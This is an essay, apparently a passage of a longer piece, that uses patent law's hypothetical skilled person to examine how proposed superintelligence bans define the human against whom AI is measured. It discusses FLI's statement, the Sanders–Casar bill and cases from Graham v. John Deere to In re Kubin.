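# Patent Law's Person Skilled in the Art as a Precedent for the Human Comparator in Superintelligence Law

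## Why look to patent law for a definition of superintelligence?

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system whose cognitive abilities exceed those of humans. Since 2025, campaigners and some legislators have proposed banning anyone from building one. They define the systems to be banned by comparing a machine with a human, but say little about who that human is. Patent examiners and judges have long experience with a similar comparison. To decide whether an invention deserves a patent, they ask what an imaginary practitioner of ordinary skill would have found obvious, and they have had to work out what that practitioner knows, which tools they use, and as of what date.

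### The definitions on offer

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI. Its more than 71,000 signatories ask for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The definition is in an introductory paragraph rather than the call itself, and describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), an announcement on the institute's website, gives a looser definition that requires outperforming all humans at only "most" cognitive tasks and omits "significantly". A system that beat everyone alive at 60% of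 tasks and lost at the rest would meet only the looser definition.

This does little harm in a petition, but people can go to prison for misreading a statute. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes the bill as "forthcoming". (Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a similar proposal in the United Kingdom.) The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two parts. The first covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide variety of fields or kinds of work, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment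 of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Only the first part contains a human comparator, meaning a human against whom the law measures the machine. The second depends on what a system could do to people.

The sponsors introduced the bill on September 23 and published its text. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) paraphrases the first part of the definition as beating human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes one that exceeds human cognition across domains. None of the three paraphrases includes "match", and they differ in breadth. It is unclear from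 them whether the sponsors tightened their wording after the summary or the reporters shortened it.

A law against systems that match humans would ban "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as well as superintelligence. As Roll Call explains the usual terms, AGI would equal human reasoning, while superintelligence would surpass it. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If Brockman was right, Astra would arguably fall under a ban on systems that match humans but not under a ban on systems that exceed them.

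Sanders used another comparator that day, calling superintelligence a mind "smarter than any human". In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) explores how such systems would change legal institutions and uses a definition of agents that "generally outperform humans". A technology executive whom Giella (2026) interviewed for *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* preferred "the best human minds". Each wording compares superintelligence with a different human standard.

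| Source | The human | The tasks | The required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks | significantly outperform |
| Hardin | all humans | most cognitive tasks | outperform |
| Sanders and Casar | "human cognitive performance" | a broad range of domains or tasks | match or exceed |
| Axios, quoting Sanders | any human | none named | be smarter |
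| Kolt | humans | cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities | generally outperform |
| Giella, quoting the executive | the best human minds | virtually every field | surpass |

The word now has a second official meaning in the United States. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their writing. Existing legal definitions remain in place for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*), but the president's science adviser was given 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). That deadline passed in late November, and Giella still reported confusion over the term on December 6. The order led NIST, the US standards agency, to revise its web page *Super intelligence* (2017) the day after the signing. The page covers the agency's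 ordinary work on AI research, testing and guidelines, so the term as used there includes even a spam filter. A ban needs the narrower sense, which the order does not define.

### What the wording leaves open

The first question is which human a system must surpass. "All humans" suggests the best performer alive. "Human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult, a trained professional or a whole research team. In Hardin's announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio predicts systems that surpass "most individuals", which is yet another comparator. The choice is harder when the comparison covers many fields, because nobody is at once a competent surgeon, translator, tax lawyer and chemist. A system that reached ordinary professional level in all four fields would outdo every individual across the four taken together, without beating any specialist in their own field.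 It would be superintelligent if the comparator were one person, but not if it were a panel of specialists. The sponsors' summary is compatible with either reading.

The comparison also depends on which tools the human may use. People seldom do cognitive work without tools, such as an accountant's spreadsheet or an engineer's simulation software. A system might outperform an engineer working with pencil and paper but lose to the same engineer using simulation software. If the engineer may also use an AI assistant, the human standard rises as assistants improve. At the extreme, a person who may consult the system being tested can hardly do worse than it does, so no system would ever qualify as superintelligent.

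The date used to measure human ability matters because tools and training change. Congress could use the year of enactment, in which case the abilities of people in 2026 would still govern a case in 2040. It could instead use the date when a company trains the system, when it releases the system, or when a prosecutor brings a charge. The standard would then probably rise over time, and a system that was illegal to build in one year might be legal a few years later.

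"Match", "exceed" and "significantly outperform" describe three different margins, and none has a unit. A system might take a minute to give an answer as good as one that takes an expert a week. Whether it matches or exceeds the expert depends on whether speed counts as part of performance. The number of copies of a system raises the same difficulty. Kolt quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with a great many copies of a model working together. Each copy might only match a gifted person, while together they far exceed any team a human employer could assemble.

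Last, someone has to decide whether a system meets the definition. Sanders and Casar's bill would create a cabinet-level agency to enforce the ban, with a board of AI experts to advise it. According to Roll Call, companies would submit plans to the agency before development and need its final approval before public deployment. The agency's staff would presumably make the first comparison. The bill also carries criminal penalties, so a judge and jury could later face the same question and answer it differently. They might even have to judge a system that nobody has built, since the definition includes any system that someone could easily modify to meet it.

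The same bill partly avoids comparing systems with humans. Its temporary pause applies to systems whose training takes 10^25 or more computing operations, as Stan reports, and a company can count those. But the number of training operations only roughly predicts a system's abilities. The sponsors kept the human comparator for the permanent ban, which concerns only what a system can do.

### Patents, prior art and the skilled person

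A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, which in most countries is twenty years from the application. In return, the inventor publishes how the invention works, and anyone may use it once the patent ends.

To earn a patent, an invention must be both new and not obvious. For up to two decades, everyone else must pay the patent's owner to use the invention or go without it. The public accepts this restriction because, without the prospect of a patent, the invention might have come much later or not at all. The law excludes obvious improvements because whoever next needed them would have made them anyway, so patents on them would restrict the public for no benefit. Such patents would also keep competitors from taking the small, routine steps by which any trade improves its products.

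Examiners compare an invention with the prior art, which is knowledge that was already publicly available, such as older patents, journal articles and products on sale. In the United States the cut-off is, with some exceptions, the effective filing date ("filing date" for short), usually the day of the inventor's first application. If a single item of prior art contains the whole invention, the invention is not new. If none does, the examiner must still decide whether the difference from the prior art was a real advance or was obvious.

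Under section 103 of the US Patent Act, an invention can be patented only if it would not have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", "art" being an old word for a technical field. The European Patent Convention has a matching requirement, called "inventive step", that refers to "a person skilled in the art". Both phrases describe a hypothetical figure known as the skilled person. Tribunals presume that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, which no working engineer does, but has only ordinary ability to build on it. The level of skill is the training, experience, tools and creativity that tribunals attribute to this person. US tribunals set it for each field from a list of factors.

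Suppose a company applies for a patent on a bicycle lamp that switches itself on at dusk. Street lamps have long used light sensors to do this, but nobody has yet put one in a bicycle lamp, so the product is new. The skilled person here is an ordinary designer of bicycle lamps who also knows about the sensors in street lamps. That designer would very likely have thought of adding the sensor to a bicycle lamp, because it does the same job in both, so the company should get no patent. The company would have a much better case if the headlights of passing cars had repeatedly made the sensor switch the lamp off, designers had tried for years to prevent this, and the company had found a solution no one expected.

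Both answers depend on the choice of person. A commuter who has never opened a lamp might find even the first version ingenious, while a brilliant optical physicist might find the second trivial. The answers also depend on the tools available. If every lamp designer had software that tried thousands of sensor arrangements overnight, the clever fix might take a morning of routine work. Finally, they depend on the date, since a fix that looks obvious to a judge ten years later may not have been obvious when the company filed.

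### Why the analogy is worth testing

Patent law's skilled person is closer to what a superintelligence threshold needs than the better-known reasonable person of negligence law. The threshold is the legal line beyond which an AI system counts as superintelligent and is illegal. The reasonable person measures how much care someone took, while the skilled person measures technical ability in a named field at a named date. US courts have compared inventions with the work of an ordinary practitioner since 1851, and Congress put the test into the patent statute in 1952. The comparator has changed with each field as practitioners took up new instruments, then computers, and now AI. Patent law has at least a formal answer to three of the five questions about the human comparator: the human is an ordinary practitioner of the relevant field, the date is the filing date, and examiners decide first,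 with courts able to review them. It has no such answer on tools or margin. The US provision on obviousness doesn't mention tools, and its only measure of margin is the word "obvious", so tribunals have had to work out both case by case. Their decisions are a long record of what happens when a legislature writes a human into a legal test and lets others fill in the details.

The comparison is only an analogy, so any lesson for AI law is an inference from another field. No law has adopted the skilled person as a measure of superintelligence, and neither the *Statement on Superintelligence* nor the sponsors' summary mentions patents. An examiner applies the skilled person to an invention, which is fixed and has a written description, whereas a superintelligence threshold applies to a machine's abilities, which its owner can alter and tests may miss. The skilled person also has ordinary skill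 by definition, while the statement's signatories have in mind a machine that outperforms everyone.

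## How do courts construct the skilled person?

American tribunals base the skilled person on one sentence of section 103 in the U.S. Code, *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*. The section does not define what this person knows or can do. Its drafters were aware of this gap and wrote in their official note that they hoped the new wording would stabilize the law and serve as a basis for criteria that might be worked out later. Congress has amended the section several times since 1952 without adding any criteria for the person's skill, so the courts have developed them.

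The section does settle that how an inventor reached the invention counts neither for nor against them, whether it took ten years of failed experiments or came as a sudden idea.

### The inquiries of *Graham v. John Deere*

In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court told tribunals how to decide whether an invention was obvious under the section. They first establish what the prior art contains, how it differs from the patent's claims (the numbered sentences at the end that define what the patent covers), and what level of skill is ordinary in the field. They then judge obviousness from those facts. They may also weigh secondary considerations, which are evidence from outside the technical comparison, such as the product's commercial success, a long-felt need in the industry, or other people's failed attempts to meet that need.

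Graham v. John Deere concerned a clamp that lets the shank of a plow spring upward when it hits a buried rock. Graham's new version put the shank below a hinge plate instead of above it, which supposedly let the shank flex along its whole length. The Supreme Court said that a person of ordinary skill who wanted more flex would have seen at once that the two parts should be swapped. It did not specify that person's education or experience, although it had just instructed lower courts to determine the level of ordinary skill.

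Another case decided in the same opinion shows how much can depend on the choice of field. Cook Chemical, an insecticide maker, held a patent on a spray pump that came fitted to the bottle, under a cap that stopped leaks during shipping. The seal closely resembled one in Livingstone's earlier patent for a cap that covered pouring spouts. Cook Chemical argued that pouring spouts were a different field from pump sprayers. The court disagreed because the inventor had been trying to solve a mechanical closure problem, and it made no difference that the liquid was insecticide. The skilled person was therefore, in effect, a designer of closures who knew Livingstone's cap, and the court held the patent invalid.

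No measurement could have settled that dispute, because "insecticide sprayers" and "closures for liquid containers" both accurately describe what the inventor was working on. The broader description brings in more prior art, which makes it more likely that some of it comes close to the invention.

Apparently nobody struggling with the sprayer had looked up Livingstone's patent. The court called this irrelevant, since anyone could have found it with a patent search. The US patent office's manual for examiners contains the same rule, under *Level of Ordinary Skill in the Art*. The rule protects the public, which would lose something it already had if an inventor could patent what the trade had overlooked in published work.

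Tribunals adopt the fiction that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art. But they are supposed to base the person's ability on how capable ordinary workers in the field really were.

### Setting the level of skill

The usual list of factors for the level of skill is the one that Smith (1995), in *In Re Gpac Inc*, gave for the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals. The list has five entries:

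- the type of problems that arise in the field
- earlier solutions to those problems
- how fast innovations come
- how sophisticated the technology is
- how educated the field's active workers are

The patent office's manual quotes the list and adds, from the same ruling, that some factors may be missing in a given case and one or more may predominate.

Some of the factors describe the workers directly, and the rest are indirect evidence about them. If a field's practitioners routinely solve hard problems with complicated equipment, they are probably able people, and a tribunal will credit the skilled person with more ability. But the list gives no weights or scale for the factors, so two tribunals could agree on every factor and still define the skilled person differently. The list does not mention tools, though a tribunal could consider them under the sophistication of the technology. Dailey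 (2007) complained in *Daiichi Sankyo Co. v. Apotex, Inc. (Fed. Cir. 2007) (reissued as precedential)* that the Federal Circuit's case law gave little guidance on defining the skilled person, even though so much of patent law depends on the definition.

Dailey cites an older list, from 1983, that includes a sixth factor, the inventor's education. This factor seems inconsistent with a statute that makes the inventor's mind irrelevant. The likely justification is that inventors tend to resemble their colleagues, so their training is evidence of their colleagues' training, though it is poor evidence if the inventor is unusually gifted.

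Courts normally describe the skilled person in a line or two, like the requirements in a job advertisement. In a car pedal patent case that reached the Supreme Court in 2007, the trial judge specified a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering or equivalent time in industry, plus familiarity with pedal control systems. The judge based this on expert testimony and on what the two companies had agreed.

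### Ordinary creativity

That pedal case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007), changed what a tribunal may assume this engineer would think of. In older cars, a cable ran from the accelerator to the engine. Once computers controlled the engine, the pedal needed an electronic sensor to transmit its position. Justice Kennedy, writing for a unanimous court, recounted that inventors had already patented pedals that shorter drivers could move closer. In one of these, by Asano, the pivot stayed fixed while the pedal moved. Others had patented sensors for pedals, and in 1994 Chevrolet was making trucks with sensors mounted on the pedal's support bracket. The disputed patent, which Teleflex controlled, claimed an adjustable pedal with a sensor that was mounted on a fixed support and responded to a fixed pivot.

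The Federal Circuit had been requiring challengers to show a teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine earlier inventions, and it applied this test strictly. Asano had designed his pedal so that drivers would need the same force at every setting, while Teleflex's inventor wanted a smaller and cheaper electronic pedal. The court therefore saw no reason why someone with that aim would turn to Asano's design.

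The justices found this unrealistic. A pedal designer looking for an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot would not ignore one merely because its inventor had built it for another purpose. Ordinary practitioners can often combine the teachings of several patents, and a court may take into account the inferences and creative steps they would normally make. The court described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". It held that such a person could have added a sensor to Asano's pedal and would have seen the benefits of doing so, so the claim was obvious.

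The opinion describes several limits on ordinary creativity. Almost every invention consists of known parts, so a challenger who only finds each part in the prior art has not proved the invention obvious. There should also be a reason to combine the parts, and the tribunal should state it explicitly. An approach may count as obvious because it was obvious to try, but only if there was a need or market pressure to solve the problem and a finite number of identified, predictable solutions within the skilled person's technical grasp. The court contrasted the pedal with a battery that it had found non-obvious in 1966, even though the battery's components were already known. Its inventor, Adams, had used electrodes that earlier publications warned were risky, and they worked together unexpectedly well.

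None of this establishes how creative a person of "ordinary" skill is. The opinion gives examples of obvious and non-obvious inventions, and a tribunal must decide where a new invention falls among them. Since 2007, a challenger has been able to argue from common sense, market demand and the usual practices of the trade, without a document that points to the combination.

### The filing date and hindsight

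The tribunal has to assess the skilled person's knowledge and skill as of a single date. Until 2011 the statute used the date of invention. Congress then replaced it with the filing date for applications made from March 2013 onward. According to the patent office's guidance for examiners, *AIA 35 U.S.C. 103*, the change matters less in practice than it might seem, because examiners already used the filing date unless an applicant proved an earlier date of invention. The new rule mainly removes disputes over who had the idea when, and it ties the assessment to a date anyone can look up.

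It is harder for judges to set aside what they themselves have learned since the filing date. A trial may take place fifteen years later, when the invention is widely sold and everyone in the courtroom has read the patent. They are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an invention more obvious once one knows it. In *Graham*, the Supreme Court warned against reading the invention back into the prior art. In *KSR*, it repeated the warning but refused to let lower courts guard against hindsight with rigid rules that exclude common sense.

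Secondary considerations are one of the few checks that do not depend on anyone's imagination. If capable people wanted a solution for years, had the means to find it and failed, it probably was not obvious, however simple it looks now. Another reason to use them, according to *Graham*, is that judges are better at questions of economics and motive than at technical ones. Their weight is less certain. The Supreme Court said in *Graham* (1966) that tribunals "might" use them. The Federal Circuit required tribunals to consider all the evidence bearing on obviousness in *Environmental Designs, Ltd. v. Union Oil Co. of California* (1983), and called secondary considerations essential in *In re Rouffet* (1998).

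Cook Chemical had good evidence of this kind. Its supplier had tried for years to make a sprayer that would ship without leaking, and the patented one sold widely. The justices were not persuaded, because the sprayer differed only slightly from the prior art and failures before Livingstone's patent appeared in 1953 didn't show what was obvious afterward. Sales are even weaker evidence when price or advertising could explain them.

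### Judges, juries and expert witnesses

A patent office examiner first decides both the facts and whether the invention is obvious. An applicant who loses can appeal to a board within the office and then to the Federal Circuit, as the company GPAC did after an examiner rejected its claims. Once the office has granted a patent, disputes over it usually go to a trial court, where a company accused of infringement argues that the office should not have granted it. The court starts by presuming that the patent is valid.

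The content of the prior art, its differences from the claims, the level of skill and any secondary considerations are questions of fact, decided by a jury or by a judge sitting alone. Whether those facts made the invention obvious is a question of law. An appeal court decides the legal question afresh but accepts the trial court's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. The trial court is therefore supposed to determine the skilled person's qualifications, and it is notable when appeal judges replace them.

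Most of the evidence about this person comes from expert witnesses, whom the parties choose and pay. Experts testify about who worked in the field, what those people knew, and how they would have understood a particular article or patent. Their testimony can sometimes fill a gap in the documents. *Post-KSR* (2007), a post on the law blog Filewrapper, describes a case in which the Federal Circuit let an obviousness defense go forward based only on an expert's testimony that there would have been a reason to modify the prior art. But expert testimony isn't always enough. The Supreme Court found the pedal obvious even though one of Teleflex's experts had called it a "simple, elegant, and novel combination".

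Expert witnesses usually know far more than an ordinary practitioner, but they must describe what someone less able would have thought many years ago. Klarquist's *Person Having Ordinary Skill In The Art (“PHOSITA”)*, a law firm's digest of rulings, notes a 2021 decision in which the Federal Circuit accepted that a skilled person might have access to an expert but warned that the skilled person is not an expert.

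### General practitioner or ear specialist?

*Daiichi Sankyo v. Apotex* (2007) shows how the choice of person can decide a case. Daiichi, a Japanese drug company, owned a patent with an April 1988 filing date on treating bacterial ear infections with drops containing the antibiotic ofloxacin. Apotex wanted to sell a generic version, and Daiichi sued. The trial judge upheld the patent, but the Federal Circuit reversed. Within a month, Roche's lawyers, who were arguing about the skilled person in a different patent case, sent the appeal opinion to their own judge. Roche's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2007) reproduces it in full.

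The trial judge had decided that the skilled person was a pediatrician or general practitioner, the doctors who usually see ear infections first. Apotex had argued for someone who develops drugs, or an ear specialist with training in drug formulation. Neither side had offered much argument, so the judge looked to earlier cases about medical treatments. The only binding one concerned an osteoporosis drug, and the skilled person in it was a doctor who treated osteoporosis patients. But the parties to that case had not disputed this description, and the Federal Circuit held that the case could not settle the question when the parties disagreed about who the skilled person was.

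The appeal judges used the six-factor list to construct their own skilled person. They defined the field as creating a compound that treats ear infections without damaging the patient's hearing. The three inventors were a professor specializing in diseases of the ear, nose and throat, a clinical development manager at Daiichi, and an antibiotics researcher there. A company document from 1987 showed that ear, nose and throat specialists were asking for such a product. Most of the patent's description dealt with tests on guinea pigs, which family doctors do not normally perform. The court reasoned that a family doctor could prescribe the drops but could not have developed them without special training. It concluded that the skilled person was a developer of ear treatments, or an ear specialist with training in drug formulation.

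Redefining the skilled person as an ear specialist made a 1986 article by Horst Ganz relevant. Ganz had treated middle-ear infections with drops of ciprofloxacin, a close chemical relative of ofloxacin, and reported no side effects in any patient. He added that only ear specialists should use such drugs, and only in difficult cases. The trial judge had therefore set the article aside, because its intended readers were more expert than the skilled person as he had defined them. Apotex's expert testified that an ear specialist reading the article would have thought ofloxacin very likely to be as effective as ciprofloxacin, and safe. Daiichi's expert had said that the article disclosed "nothing at all" relevant, but mainly because Ganz was not writing for general practitioners. The only other objection, that one cannot infer one antibiotic's safety from another's, was unsupported. The court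 held the patent invalid.

The Federal Circuit reached a different result from the lower court because it defined the skilled person differently. The article, the drug and the date were the same in both courts. The result also did not depend on the new doctrine of ordinary creativity, because the Federal Circuit first issued its opinion ten weeks after *KSR* and did not cite it.

The appeal court's choice of human is debatable. Daiichi's main claim covered a method of treatment that general practitioners, among others, would carry out, but the court looked to the people who would devise such a treatment. That fits section 103 better, since a test of whether someone would have thought of an invention should concern people whose work is to think of such things. The court's use of the inventors' careers is less convincing. If inventors raise the standard merely by being specialists, the same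 drops could in principle be obvious when a professor invents them and patentable when a family doctor does. The court did have other evidence, including the guinea pigs and the demand among specialists, and would probably have reached the same result without considering the inventors' careers.

Patent owners generally want a skilled person of modest ability, to whom little is obvious, and challengers want a more capable one. A patent must also explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, which restrains both sides. If an owner insists on a skilled person of modest ability, the patent may explain too little for such a person.

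### What would a British team have done?

The basic question is the same in European law, but the European Patent Office emphasizes that an invention is obvious only if the skilled person *would* have arrived at it in the hope of solving the technical problem at hand, not merely if they *could* have. A lamp designer could put any of a thousand sensors in a bicycle lamp, but would try a particular one only for a reason. The US test has a similar element, since *KSR* also calls for a reason to combine known elements, but European tribunals make the could/would distinction a standard step.

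British courts apply the same statutory idea by their own method. They identify the skilled person and that person's common general knowledge, work out the inventive concept, compare it with the prior art, and ask whether the differences would have been obvious to someone unaware of the invention. The UK patent office's *Manual of Patent Practice* describes the skilled person as good at their job, neither a Nobel laureate nor the lowest common denominator. The skilled person can make routine workshop improvements but does not think laterally. One judge remarked that such a person, if real, would be very boring, "a nerd". The skilled person also would not try every possible combination or take steps they did not think worthwhile.

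The British skilled person is somewhat closer to a real worker than the American one. They know only what is common knowledge in the trade and are generally unaware of individual patents and papers. When a challenger relies on a particular document, the court assumes that the skilled person reads it with interest, but not that they will see its significance. British courts deny the skilled person any inventive capacity, while American courts grant them ordinary creativity. The practical difference is probably smaller than this wording suggests, because both allow routine adaptation but not invention.

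Since many products need several kinds of expertise, the skilled person may be a team. The manual's example is a cigarette lighter that makes its spark with a piezoelectric crystal, which produces a voltage under pressure. The idea would have occurred to a lighter manufacturer, who would then have consulted someone who understood the crystals, so the law could treat the two as one team. But the tribunal may not use hindsight to assemble a team. In a case about finding undersea oil with an electromagnetic survey, the Court of Appeal asked whether either the exploration geophysicist or the survey specialist would have thought to bring in the other. If neither would have, the combination was not obvious, even though a team of both might have seen it immediately.

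*Abbott v Dexcom* (Arnold, 2025), a Court of Appeal judgment from December 2025, shows current practice. Abbott's patent concerned monitors that people with diabetes wear to track their blood glucose. In 2009, the relevant date, the leading monitors came in two parts. Users inserted a sensor that lasted three to seven days, then attached a reusable electronics unit by hand. The patent covered a sensor and electronics that the manufacturer had joined and packed inside a device with a needle for inserting them. Dexcom, a competitor, argued that this was obvious from an earlier patent application by Heller, which described a joined version among other designs.

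Abbott and Dexcom agreed that the team needed electronic and mechanical engineers, but disagreed over how far a leader with experience of glucose monitors would direct it. The trial judge, Mr Justice Mellor, settled on a design engineer and an electronic engineer within a wider group, and held that neither needed to have worked on glucose monitors. This finding weakened the evidence of Abbott's only expert, who had led teams developing the monitors for years but had no working knowledge of either discipline. Dexcom called one expert from each. Neither had helped to develop a glucose monitor before 2009, but the mechanical engineer's evidence largely persuaded the judge.

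Abbott's patent did not explain how to make a working sensor or how the needle should engage with it. The patent would have been useless unless its readers already knew these things, so Mellor also added them to the team's common knowledge.

Abbott argued that getting from Heller to its invention took twelve separate steps, and that only hindsight made them look easy. Mellor, the judge, thought most of them were routine choices that any engineer would have to make when turning a schematic drawing into a product. Abbott also asked why Dexcom had not sold a joined monitor until 2022 if the idea was so obvious. Mellor attributed the delay to commercial reasons, since the electronics had become cheaper in the meantime and Dexcom already had another system on the market. He found the claims obvious and revoked the patent.

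The companies then settled, but Abbott still wanted its patent back, so a lawyer for the head of the UK patent office defended the judgment on appeal. British appeal judges overturn a finding on obviousness only if the trial judge made an error of law or principle, whereas the Federal Circuit decides obviousness afresh. The appeal judges found such an error in Mellor's judgment. He had interpreted the main claim as limited to devices in which the user pushes the needle in by hand and a mechanism such as a spring pulls it out, but the device he found obvious inserted the needle automatically.

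During the hearing, Lord Justice Lewison asked what would have motivated the team to give up automatic insertion, which looked like a step backward. Nobody could point to evidence of a motive. None of the earlier monitors had combined manual insertion with automatic retraction. Heller did mention that a user might apply the force by hand, so the team very likely could have built such a device, but there was no evidence that it would have. The court therefore set the revocation aside. Arnold stressed that the outcome depended on how the trial judge had read the claim and on the evidence Dexcom had chosen to present. Dexcom had never needed to prove a manual version obvious, because its own product fell outside so narrow a claim.

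## How have new tools raised the skilled person's level?

Section 103 has described the skilled person in the same few words since 1952, though an ordinary engineer's skills have changed greatly since then. Courts have not needed Congress to change the wording because they determine the level of skill anew for each field and date. A technique that practitioners have adopted can therefore count toward that level in the next case, even if no earlier case mentioned it.

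### From doorknobs to genes

In *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851), the US Supreme Court considered a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of the usual metal or wood. As Abbott recounts in *Everything Is Obvious*, the court held the patent invalid because the change took no more skill than "an ordinary mechanic acquainted with the business" possessed. Patent law already used a similar standard to judge patent descriptions. *The Devil in the Details* (Dzeguze, 2009) cites an 1846 case in which the court asked whether a mechanic of ordinary skill could understand a patent's description.

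Later judges adapted this worker to the technology in each case. *The Ghost in the Patent System* (Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen, 2022) mentions a 1910 suit over the Wright brothers' airplane patent, in which Judge Learned Hand used a "skilled operator" in place of the mechanic and considered what that person would do with the tiller ropes. Congress replaced the mechanic with today's statutory phrase in 1952. In a 2009 case about gene cloning, the Federal Circuit could refer to "a researcher of ordinary skill in this art" without an amendment to the statute.

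Jonathan Darrow's *The Neglected Dimension of Patent Law's PHOSITA Standard* (2009) traces the skilled person, the statute's "person having ordinary skill in the art" (PHOSITA), to *Hotchkiss*. The neglected dimension is time, and the paper argues that the standard should rise as ordinary practitioners become more capable.

But the standard has also risen for reasons that had nothing to do with practitioners. In 1941 the Supreme Court demanded a "flash of creative genius" from inventors, which made patents much harder to get. Congress rejected that test in 1952. Dzeguze argues that in *KSR*, the 2007 car pedal case, the court credited the skilled person with creativity without citing any authority. Unlike a new tool, which affects only the fields where people use it, legal changes of this kind affect every field at once.

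### How a tool becomes ordinary

A new technique reaches the skilled person in stages. The skilled person knows about it once it is published, but may not yet be able to rely on it. If early users get it to work one time in ten, an invention that depends on it is hardly obvious. Over the years, practitioners refine the technique, someone writes a manual, and suppliers start selling the materials ready-made. When most people in the field use it routinely, a tribunal will presume that the skilled person can too, and that its predictable results are within ordinary skill. No court has adopted these stages as a formal test, but they fit the evidence that judges look for.

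The main legal standard is a "reasonable expectation of success", which the Federal Circuit used in a 1988 genetic engineering case, *In re O'Farrell*. The court distinguished this from cases where an invention might be worth trying without being obvious, either because a researcher would have to try numerous possibilities with no indication of which might work, or because the prior art offers a promising new approach but only general guidance on how to carry it out.

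A better tool can take an invention out of either situation. A detailed protocol replaces general guidance, and a fast screening machine shortens a long search. The Federal Circuit later referred to options that are few "or easily traversed", and how easily someone can test ten thousand candidates depends almost entirely on their equipment.

Abbott proposes testing directly how widely practitioners have adopted a tool. Inventive machines should count toward the level of skill once using them is the standard approach in a field or to a particular kind of problem. He would also add "technologies used by active workers" to the Federal Circuit's list of factors. Burk and Lemley's *Is Patent Law Technology Specific?* fits this proposal, since it describes the level of skill as a kind of median. On that view, a tool is surely part of ordinary skill if nine tenths of the field own it, but not if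 only a tenth do.

A new tool can raise the skilled person's level for some problems but not others. *The Struggling Hypothetical* (Ni, 2026) describes two long-established ways of designing drugs by computer. If chemists know the three-dimensional shape of a drug's target, the molecule in the body it should act on, they can design a compound to fit it. If they don't, they can work from compounds already known to bind to the target, provided there are enough of them. A chemist may use both methods every week and still have no dependable way to design a drug for a target when neither kind of data exists. It would be a mistake to call a drug for that target obvious merely because everyone in the field has the software.

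In *Pfizer v. Apotex* (2007), the Federal Circuit accepted that a technique can take a great deal of time, money and effort and still be routine to a person of ordinary skill. The case concerned a particular salt of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug. Pfizer's chemists had tested several salts to find one that made good tablets, and the court held their choice obvious. The skilled person therefore has resources for research as well as an education, though courts seldom say how extensive those resources are. The court ruled a few weeks before *KSR*, so judges were already willing to count routine experiments against a patent under the older law, at least in some fields.

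### Gene cloning, 1990 to 2009

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its gene specifies each one with a codon, a group of three chemical letters. To find a gene for cloning, researchers could search a "library" of DNA copies made from some tissue with a probe. The probe was a short, labeled piece of DNA made to stick to the right copy, and researchers could work out its sequence if they knew part of the amino acid chain.

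Thomas Deuel and three colleagues isolated the cow and human genes for a growth factor, a protein that makes cells divide and helps to repair tissue. They purified the protein from cow uterus, identified its first 25 amino acids, and used a probe based on these to find the cow gene. They then used the cow gene as a probe to find the human one in a DNA library made from placenta. They applied for a patent in January 1990 and filed an expanded application that June, according to the Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences' *Ex Parte Thomas F. Deuel* (1993).

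The examiner rejected the claims based on two documents. One, by Bohlen, described what seemed to be the same protein, found in brain tissue, and gave its first 19 amino acids. The other was a 1982 laboratory manual on cloning by Maniatis and others. The board agreed, remarking that examiners constantly advised it that cloning was routine. In the examiners' view, publishing a protein's sequence in effect published its gene.

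The Federal Circuit's *In Re Thomas F. Deuel* (1995) reversed that decision. Even if cloning was routine, the judges considered a general cloning method "essentially irrelevant" to whether specific molecules were obvious. Deuel had claimed molecules, so the examiner needed prior art that suggested those molecules. Bohlen's protein did not, because many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. There are 64 codons for only 20 amino acids, or roughly three each, so a protein of 168 amino acids, like Deuel's, could have something like 10^80 DNA sequences. Nobody could have picked out the right one in advance, and the court reasoned that "what cannot be contemplated or conceived cannot be obvious".

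This argument is correct about prediction, but a researcher with a good probe does not have to guess among 10^80 sequences, because the probe retrieves the natural gene from the cell. The board had asked whether an ordinary researcher could have obtained the molecule, while the court asked whether that researcher could have pictured it beforehand. Under the court's approach, cloning could have become highly reliable without making any new gene obvious.

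The Federal Circuit took the other approach in *In re Kubin* (2009). Marek Kubin and Raymond Goodwin claimed DNA for NAIL, a protein on the surface of natural killer cells that helps activate them against tumors and viruses. An earlier patent by Valiante described the same protein under another name, along with an antibody that binds to it and a five-step protocol for using that antibody to find the gene. The patent referred readers to a 1989 manual by Sambrook and others for the laboratory methods. This was the second edition of the manual that the examiner had cited against Deuel.

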